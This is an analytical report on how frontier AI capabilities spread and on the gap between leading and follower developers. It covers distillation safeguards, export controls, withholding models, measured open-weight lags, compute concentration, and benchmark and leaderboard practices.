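The leading laboratories had begun to share less long before 2026. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with newer models describe safety tests at length but training only briefly.

Keeping training methods secret has limited effect, because employees take what they know to their next employer. Toner notes that an important training secret may fit into one sentence. She also argues that companies should not use competition as an excuse to hide everything. Governments would benefit from knowing the results of safety tests, the goals a model is trained to pursue and how much of a laboratory's own research AI already does, and this information would give a competitor little help in building a model.

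To protect its models' outputs, Anthropic has built programs that look for suspicious traffic patterns, and its models now summarise their reasoning. It is also developing ways to make answers less useful as training data. The joint advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers to make the copied data less useful.

Altered answers could harm honest users, who might never find out why their results were poor. Anthropic says the signs of distillation are a large volume of similar requests, concentrated on a few valuable skills. A university group that runs a model through thousands of benchmark questions would produce a similar pattern, though on a smaller scale. If a company mistook such a group for distillers and altered the answers it received, the group would publish scores that were too low. Toner warns more generally that measures against misuse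 will also catch legitimate customers.

A laboratory can also keep its strongest model from most customers. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to find and repair weaknesses in software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September, but the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers can use its full cyber functions. Both companies justify these limits by citing the damage an attacker could do. The limits also leave competitors with fewer outputs to copy.

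The US government also restricted computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Guidance issued on 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported the first signs of delay at Chinese AI developers. Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to people familiar with the matter (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas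 computing.

If this account is accurate, it is some of the best evidence that copied outputs mattered, because a safeguard against copying can't delay a developer that doesn't depend on it. But the account rests on unnamed sources, and companies short of chips can be late for several reasons. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that week, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

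A company that is blocked from distilling one laboratory's models can switch to another's. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Safeguards at two laboratories will do little if a third has a model nearly as good and checks its customers less carefully. Toner therefore recommends that the Justice Department make clear that companies may work together against distillation, since their lawyers worry about competition law.

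### Who waits when a laboratory withholds a model

The argument for withholding a dangerous model is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them, and a capable user can remove the safeguards. Anthropic similarly argues that a model distilled from another is unlikely to keep the original's protections. That is plausible if the copy's developer discards every refusal before training, but protections aren't always lost. In the Berkeley experiments of 2023, the imitation models picked up some of ChatGPT's reluctance to answer along with its style.

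Restriction can also delay the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines this with a model published in July. Each group of users obtains an adequate substitute for the withheld model after a random time, through independent development, theft, distillation or a rival's release. A group's rate, λ, determines how quickly this happens, and the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the group is still without a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so releasing the model at once adds this much to the group's expected capability at that time:

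gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. With q set to 1 and Commey's starting values for the first two groups, the results after one year are:

| Group | Rate | Average wait | Has a substitute after a year anyway | Gain from immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
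| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | About 0% | About 1.00 |

A state agency may be able to copy or steal what it needs, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software wait for someone to offer it to them. Withholding then gives the stronger attackers an advantage over the defenders, as happens in the model whenever the attackers' rate is higher than the defenders'. The last row is the best argument for withholding, since people with few resources and bad intentions gain the most from a public release.

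Distillation is one way to obtain a substitute, and the rates of independent ways add up. If distillation contributed 0.30 of the well-resourced attackers' 0.95 (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one), a laboratory that blocked it completely would reduce their rate to 0.65. That is just below the defenders' 0.70, so withholding would no longer favour the attackers. But if the same controls also shut out defenders who get access through intermediaries, the defenders' rate would fall too.

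Giving selected defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is a compromise. It helps only if they have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before any general release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With defenders who need six months on average (μ = 2), attackers at 0.95 and a six-month head start, P is 52%. A full year raises it to 64%. No head start, however long, can raise it above 68%, because some attackers will find a substitute first. Faster deployment would therefore help more than a longer delay.

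Commey also compared four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, across thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best under some combinations, and how often depended heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The results therefore don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI should release more. The analysis does separate a laboratory's interests from society's, because the laboratory counts its own profit and may bear only part of the harm its AI model causes. Withholding a model for safety also protects a company's sales, so the decision is weak evidence that everyone else is better off waiting.

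## How long the spread takes, and whether it closes the gap

Withholding a model achieves little if everyone else soon has a substitute. Researchers can estimate how long users of open-weight models wait by checking how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. A developer with a small budget who had to train a model alone would probably wait longer. But the lag can stay at a few months for years, so a short lag doesn't mean that the followers are catching up.

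### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the time since the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The leading models scored 8 points higher on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

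Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so by these scores K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. The open-weight lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

The scores are uncertain, though, and K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models, and the average lag would be six months if Epoch AI required a higher score outright.

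Epoch AI gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading laboratories also withhold some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a model without enough public results gets no ECI score.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some other errors overstate the gap. Private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host can lower the score. The first model to pass a threshold has also usually had some luck, which favours closed models if testers try more of them.

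A lag also measures only the delay in reaching the follower's current level. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

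### Cyber tasks and Kimi K3

Government testers have also estimated the gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in spring 2026. Two were unlikely to have leaked into training data, including a software test that CAISI built itself. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on two kinds of cyberattack task. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

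Lyptus Research measured the difficulty of cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of the hardest tasks that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail the leading ones by about 5.7 months, so at any given time they can handle tasks roughly half as long.

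| What the testers compared | Tester | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | CAISI | About 8 |
| Length of cyber tasks | Lyptus Research | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

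AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so on its tests the gap in cyber skills had narrowed by the summer. Epoch AI's October figure is no shorter, but it comes from a different set of tests. Even a model half a year behind can do harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

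Kimi K3 seemed at first to have ended the lag. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert guessed that the gap had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5 months, from a debated 6 to 9.

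Other results were less impressive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. According to Epoch AI, those models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and found it well behind the best American models at developing attacks on software, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's cyber ability is less precise than those for other models because it rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. K3 was probably at the frontier in web design but some months behind it in cyber skills, so its lag depends on which skill is measured.

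### Faster than training alone

In the worked example at the start of this report, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget waited 19 months if both budgets stayed fixed and 10 months if both grew. The measured lags are shorter, but they don't come from developers with exactly a tenth of the budget. A fairer comparison needs two models with similar scores and known training compute.

Epoch AI's data contain such a pair. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, after training it with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it scores 142.0 on the ECI. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2. It came out three months later and took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth as much. If the compute needed for a given level fell only 3x a year, an eightfold saving would take

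ln(8.25) / ln(3) ≈ 1.9 years

Even at the 20x a year that MIRI forecasts for catch-up progress, it would take more than eight months.

DeepSeek was therefore much faster than general progress in algorithms would explain, as we would expect if knowledge or data had spread from the leaders. We can't tell from this comparison which of the three routes mattered. DeepSeek had published methods to draw on, had OpenAI's announcement that long reasoning worked, and may have used other companies' outputs. Its engineers may also just have been more efficient than Anthropic's, who may have used more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed. And a single pair chosen from a long table is weak evidence about the average follower.

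### Three ways to make up for less compute

A follower closes the gap only if it gains more from the spread of ideas than the leader does. In April 2026 Epoch AI applied this test to developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, a group that includes many Chinese and open-weight developers. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

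Such a developer could try to invent better methods than the leaders. A shortage of compute gives it a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek's GRPO shows that a smaller laboratory can produce an influential method. But testing ideas also takes compute, and AI laboratories spend more on experiments than on anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models, so Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to stay ahead on methods than to fall behind.

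The follower could instead copy what the leaders invent. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing research. The leaders can also copy, especially from developers who publish their weights and methods.

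Distillation is the only method that clearly helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold, which is still less than tenfold.

We can combine that guess with the worked example in which both developers' effective compute grows 15x a year. If distillation saves a factor of s, a tenfold gap acts like one of 10/s, and the lag in years is

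lag = ln(10/s) / ln(15)

Without distillation, this gives a lag of 10 months. If distillation saves a factor of two, the lag falls to 7 months, and if it saves a factor of four, the lag falls to 4 months, close to Epoch AI's measured average. That agreement doesn't confirm the factor of four, because the other inputs are rough too. But the calculation shows how a follower could stay only a few months behind without closing the compute gap.

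Epoch AI thinks the difference in compute has stayed fairly steady, which may be why the lag has too. It thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers could widen, and is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because China's own chip production is hard to expand quickly, but it is less sure about later years. The leaders could also increase their lead by using their best models to speed up their own research.

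### How much of performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the importance of compute on a larger scale. They collected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and estimated each model's training compute. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted an equation of this form:

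ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50% and about 4.6 at 99%. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures how efficient a developer is compared with others, and the remainder is everything specific to one model.

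Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best-scoring models' performance to compute. Between the first and last periods they studied, shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute used to train the top model rose almost 5,000-fold.

That last figure may be too high. The first model in the comparison is Llama 2 70B, which Epoch AI estimates took 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A 5,000-fold increase would put the last model, GPT-4.5, at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. If it was below 4 × 10^27 FLOP, efficiency accounts for somewhat more of the improvement.

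Efficiency mattered much more further from the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. This reflects the access effect, but part of it may also come from distillation. The equation counts only the compute used to train the model itself and leaves out the training of any larger model it learned from, which makes small distilled models look efficient.

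The equation has other limitations. Most of the models predate the spread of reasoning models, and the compute estimate leaves out reinforcement learning. A company's efficiency also varied widely from model to model. After allowing for the developer and the period, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A follower with a very good recipe could therefore beat a careless competitor with a larger budget, though Mertens and colleagues doubt it could lead for long without comparable compute.

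### Converging scores, constant gap

The slope of 0.79 lets us work out what a fixed compute gap does to scores. Suppose the leader always has 100 times as much compute as the follower, and both benefit equally from better algorithms. A factor of 100 is two factors of ten, so the follower is always 2 × 0.79 = 1.58 behind in log-odds. If the leader scores 50%, its log-odds are 0 and the follower's are −1.58, which converts to

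1 / (1 + e^1.58) ≈ 17%

As both improve, the difference in scores shrinks:

| Leader's score (%) | Follower's score (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 90 | 65 | 25 |
| 99 | 95 | 4 |
| 99.9 | 99.5 | 0.4 |

The follower still has a hundredth of the leader's compute, although its scores alone make it look as if it has almost caught up. In the lower two rows, it still makes nearly five times as many mistakes as the leader.

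Those mistakes matter more in long tasks. If a project has 20 steps, each as hard as a test question, and any mistake ruins it, a leader that scores 99% would finish 0.99^20, or 82%, of such projects. A follower that scores 95.3% would finish 38%, so a gap of about 4 points on single questions becomes a gap of 44 points on whole projects.

Something similar may explain why AISI found a longer lag on its simulated networks than on short cyber tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests another explanation in *Import AI 465* (2026), which is that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well to new situations. Both could be true, and AISI's comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

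### Will the meek inherit the earth?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson predict that cheap models will eventually perform nearly as well as expensive ones. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises the argument. A leader and a follower both start with a training budget of $1,000. The leader's budget grows 3.6x a year and the follower's stays the same, while hardware and algorithms improve for both. The gap between their models' ability to predict text widens at first and then shrinks, because each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

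We can reproduce the pattern with example numbers. We assume that cheaper hardware and better algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by 4.24 each year, as in the opening example, and that halving a model's prediction error takes about 90 times as much compute. Both models start with an error of 1, not counting error that no model could remove.

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's error | Leader's error | Difference | Ratio |
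|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $47,000 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| 6 | $2.2 million | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| 10 | $370 million | 0.11 | 0.015 | 0.09 | 7.2 |

The difference peaks after about three years and then falls, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. This fall is the convergence Gundlach et al. predict. The ratio in the last column keeps rising over the same ten years.

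In a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, an overlapping group at MIT (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines which column matters. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it does not. They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more compute never lowers it. Benchmark scores have an upper limit, so the follower's score will eventually come close to the leader's, however much more the leader spends.

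For a measure P(C) that has no upper limit as compute C grows, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, and few useful measures do. The proof also requires that P eventually grows in a regular way. Suppose that the leader's compute after t years is b^t and the follower's is a^t, with b larger than a. Taking the logarithm gives t log b and t log a, and the difference between these grows every year. Taking it again gives log t + log log b and log t + log log a, whose difference stays constant, so a measure must grow more slowly than this for the gap to close.

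Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once a cheap model gets nearly everything right, this engineer has little reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects, and because there is no limit to how long a project can be, a larger model stays more useful. Only the first engineer would notice any convergence between the models.

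The result applies to the very long run and depends on current trends continuing. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that convergence may fail if models learn skills beyond those in human text, or if models compete directly, as in a game where a small advantage decides who wins. Thompson is an author of all three MIT papers, so they are closer to one developing argument than to independent tests.

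A policymaker worried about a particular danger needs to know whether a model can help someone do serious harm once it reaches a certain level of skill, or only if it is better than the defender's model. In the first case, cheap models will eventually reach that level, whatever the leading developers do in the meantime. In the second, the developer with more compute keeps its advantage.

### Does the spread speed up the frontier?

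Followers might also help the leaders progress faster by testing and improving what the leaders share. Yin and Wang's *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) found some evidence for this in programming contests. The problems were too hard to solve perfectly, so participants kept trying to beat the best program so far. Everyone could see every entry in the early contests, but in later ones the organisers hid the entries for the first two days. Over intervals of the same length, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see one another's work.

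Yin and Wang argue that people can improve a solution in small steps only if they can see it, and that anyone else has to find something better from scratch. In data-science contests where entries stayed secret, the current record holder's chance of setting another record fell roughly as 1/ln(n) after n attempts, while everyone else's fell as 1/n. Between the 100th attempt and the 1,000th, the record holder's chance falls by a third and everyone else's by nine-tenths.

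Yin and Wang suggest that open AI development should likewise produce more advances, and that secrecy should favour whoever already leads. The first claim needs some caution. A contestant can copy a program, change a line and test it almost for free, but an outsider who reads about a new frontier model can't afford to train one. The 2.3 figure is also based on the number of records, however small, so it doesn't mean that performance improved 2.3 times as fast. And a company that had to share every advance might spend less on the next one, whereas the contestants had no such investment to protect. The finding probably applies best to prompts, datasets and harnesses, which outsiders can modify cheaply.

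Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied competition between AI developers by following 422 models in Arena's rankings from March 2024 to September 2026. They found that developers improve most in the categories where they are furthest behind. If a developer trailed its best rival by 10 points more in one category, its next model gained about 4.8 points more there.

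Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena also fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. Developers still kept some of their particular strengths. Cohere's models, for example, did consistently better in creative writing than their overall level would suggest.

Raman and colleagues don't claim that the rankings caused any of this. Developers may have been working on their weak points anyway, and voters may find it harder to choose between two answers once both are good. Arena's ratings are also relative, so they can show that the tenth model has moved closer to the first, but not that the first is improving faster than it would have without competition.

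The reverse case is a leader that stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that is six months behind when the leading country pauses its AI development. One might expect it to catch up in six months, but in the model it takes twelve. The follower's progress each month comes from two sources:

progress = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the share of the gap that the diffusion of knowledge closes in a month. At the start, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. It contributes less as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. With Gan's value for δ, 0.106, diffusion alone would halve the gap every six and a half months but never fully close it, so the follower needs its own research to catch up completely.

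The twelve-month catch-up is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the model's parameters to match them. The model is more useful for seeing what would change the catch-up time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. If both countries paused for two years but kept adding chips, a follower that then broke the agreement would catch up in less than six months.

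For AI developers outside such a scenario, a measured lag partly reflects how much the follower is still learning from the leader. If one developer is four months behind another while both are advancing, it wouldn't necessarily catch up four months after the leader stopped. Gan's equation also assumes that knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower. If Epoch AI is right that ideas flow both ways, the leader's progress depends partly on its followers, which the equation leaves out.

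## Who sets the direction of research

A laboratory that doesn't have the best model can still influence those that do by writing the test they compete on, collecting data they train on, or inventing a method they build into their next model. Sharing benchmarks, data and techniques might therefore spread influence, but it might also concentrate it in the organisations whose work everyone uses. The effect depends on the kind of influence. A few organisations may have the most capable models, the resources to build them, or the power to choose what everyone measures, but having one of these doesn't guarantee having the others.

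### Twelve institutions and half of the uses

Before language models became dominant, machine-learning researchers mostly worked on separate tasks, such as recognising faces or translating text, and compared their programs on datasets for each task. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets these researchers chose, using data from Papers With Code, a website run by Facebook's researchers that linked papers to the datasets used in them. More than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample involved datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western.

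To measure concentration within a task, they used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. If a task has n datasets and researchers use dataset i a total of x_i times, the coefficient, corrected for small samples, is

G = Σ|x_i − x_j| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

The sum covers every pair of datasets in both orders, and x̄ is the average number of uses. G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, if a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each, the differences add up to 360 and the average is 25, so G = 360 / 600 = 0.60. The median G for all tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that G had risen by 0.11 since 2015.

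Most task communities created more datasets than they borrowed, but they used the borrowed ones more. Language research was a partial exception, as concentration grew more slowly there and researchers relied more on datasets made for their own task.

Sharing a few datasets saves small groups the expense of making large ones themselves, but whoever makes a dataset decides what it contains. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight main face recognition datasets. Koch and colleagues suspect that powerful institutions shape the research agenda in this way, but they did not test whether the datasets changed what researchers worked on.

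Publishing more datasets doesn't necessarily change this pattern. In 2024, 83% of the datasets on Hugging Face had fewer than 100 downloads, according to *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025). *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that a few datasets still dominate research on programs that recommend products or films.

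### The compute divide

Computing power is harder to share than a dataset. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large companies and the 50 top-ranked universities had become more prominent at the major AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off. They attributed the growing gap between large companies and other universities to unequal access to computing power, which they called the "compute divide".

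In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took a list of 650 notable models and studied who trained the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working without universities built 81% in 2022. Universities lacked the money for large clusters, and they also rarely employ the specialist engineers needed to run them.

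Researchers have also moved to industry. In 2004, 21% of new American PhDs in AI took jobs there, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Eastwood, who summarised a 2023 *Science* paper by Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson for MIT's business school, wrote that industry was now influencing the direction of basic research too.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own and five with universities, while universities built only one without a company. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. The list comes from Epoch AI, which selects models by hand, partly for record results and citations. It therefore misses many models, and the largest companies' models are more likely to qualify, but that can hardly explain a ratio of 87 to one.

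Many academics now study models that companies have released. In 2021, three years after Google published BERT, 65 NeurIPS papers, about 3% of the total, studied it or used it in experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that by releasing a model, a company can draw outside researchers to the topics it cares about and benefit from their improvements. It may also make its design a standard before a competitor does. Universities still choose their questions, but the models available to them affect which ones they can answer.

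### Which scores developers publish

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 39% in the announcement of only one model. The most common was the 2025 edition of AIME, the mathematics exam on which DeepSeek tested R1. It appeared in 47% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common benchmark in 16%.

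A wide choice of tests gives a developer more control over how its model appears, even though such variety looks like the opposite of what Koch and colleagues found. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests. Each will probably come first on about ten, and its developer can publish those results and omit the rest without saying anything false.

Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to tell a story of progress. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 54% of the announcements that mentioned it described it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of agents, and xAI once used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence".

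The study covers only the benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models. It leaves out the technical documents in which they usually report safety tests, which may explain why none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias or other safety problems.

Of the people who wrote the benchmarks, 44% worked in industry and 39% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49% and 33%. Developers had also helped create 36 of the tests on which they reported their own results. Baack and colleagues see a decline in independent testing, but their evidence for a trend is weaker than it appears. A developer can use its own new test in an announcement immediately, whereas an outside group's test takes time to catch on, so industry tests will be overrepresented among the newest tests in such a sample. The percentages also count authors, so a test with hundreds of authors affects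 them much more than one with five. The study dates SWE-bench Verified to 2025 instead of August 2024, which affects its list of the most widely adopted new tests.

### Private tests on a public ranking

On Arena, known in 2025 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site converts the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a vote between them is

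P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

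A developer that tests many versions has more chances to get a high rating by luck. Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good but that each one's rating has a typical error of 5 points. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 10 points too high. A developer that tests only one version doesn't get this advantage. If the versions differ in quality, some of the top-rated version's lead is real.

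LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes are added. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, so the effect matters mainly when models have similar scores. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

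They also pointed out that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the study's authors work at Cohere, as the paper discloses. Singh and colleagues explain that they became suspicious when one of their own models seemed to appear too rarely. They later submitted private versions to measure the advantage.

The votes are also useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, whose developers had shared more than the weights, received 8.9%. LMArena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The two open groups in the revised paper total 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

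Singh and colleagues tested the value of such data by training models on mixtures with different amounts of it. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the public ranking. That objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a developer with more of the data can better adapt its model to the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make.

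Willison was disappointed that the operators' first response didn't address how developers could test dozens of versions and hide all but the best. The operators then promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, they would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but it doesn't reveal the scores that developers withheld, which Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish.

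### What outsiders contribute

Shared tests also give outsiders influence over much richer organisations. Of the 15 most popular benchmarks in the study by Baack and colleagues, OpenAI made two, SimpleQA and a translation of MMLU. Researchers at Google led the work on a third, and OpenAI paid for a fourth, the cleaned-up version of the Princeton group's SWE-bench. The other 11 came mainly from university groups, non-profits and mathematics competitions, with one from the developer of a free coding tool. The largest companies therefore compete mostly on tests they did not write, although some of the authors had ties to industry.

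A public test also lets outsiders check a claim without the developer's permission. FutureHouse could challenge the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because anyone could read them, and critics of Arena relied partly on data that its operators had released. Public tests also let small developers show what they have achieved. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Models with similar scores can still differ greatly on harder work, but without common tests the comparison would have been hard to make.

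People who can criticise a test can't necessarily change what developers do. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in the 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse published its audit in July, partly because the exam was new and still gaining users. The audit led the organisers to review their answers, but it didn't stop developers from using the exam.

Outsiders have contributed methods as well as tests. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mainly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, the operation in which a transformer compares every pair of tokens. An input of 8,192 tokens requires a table of about 67 million values, and a model computes many such tables. Chips spent much of their time moving these values in and out of slow memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never stores the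 whole table, yet the result is mathematically the same. PyTorch, the programming library Meta started, included the method within a year, and engineers at Nvidia and Meta later helped write a version for newer chips.

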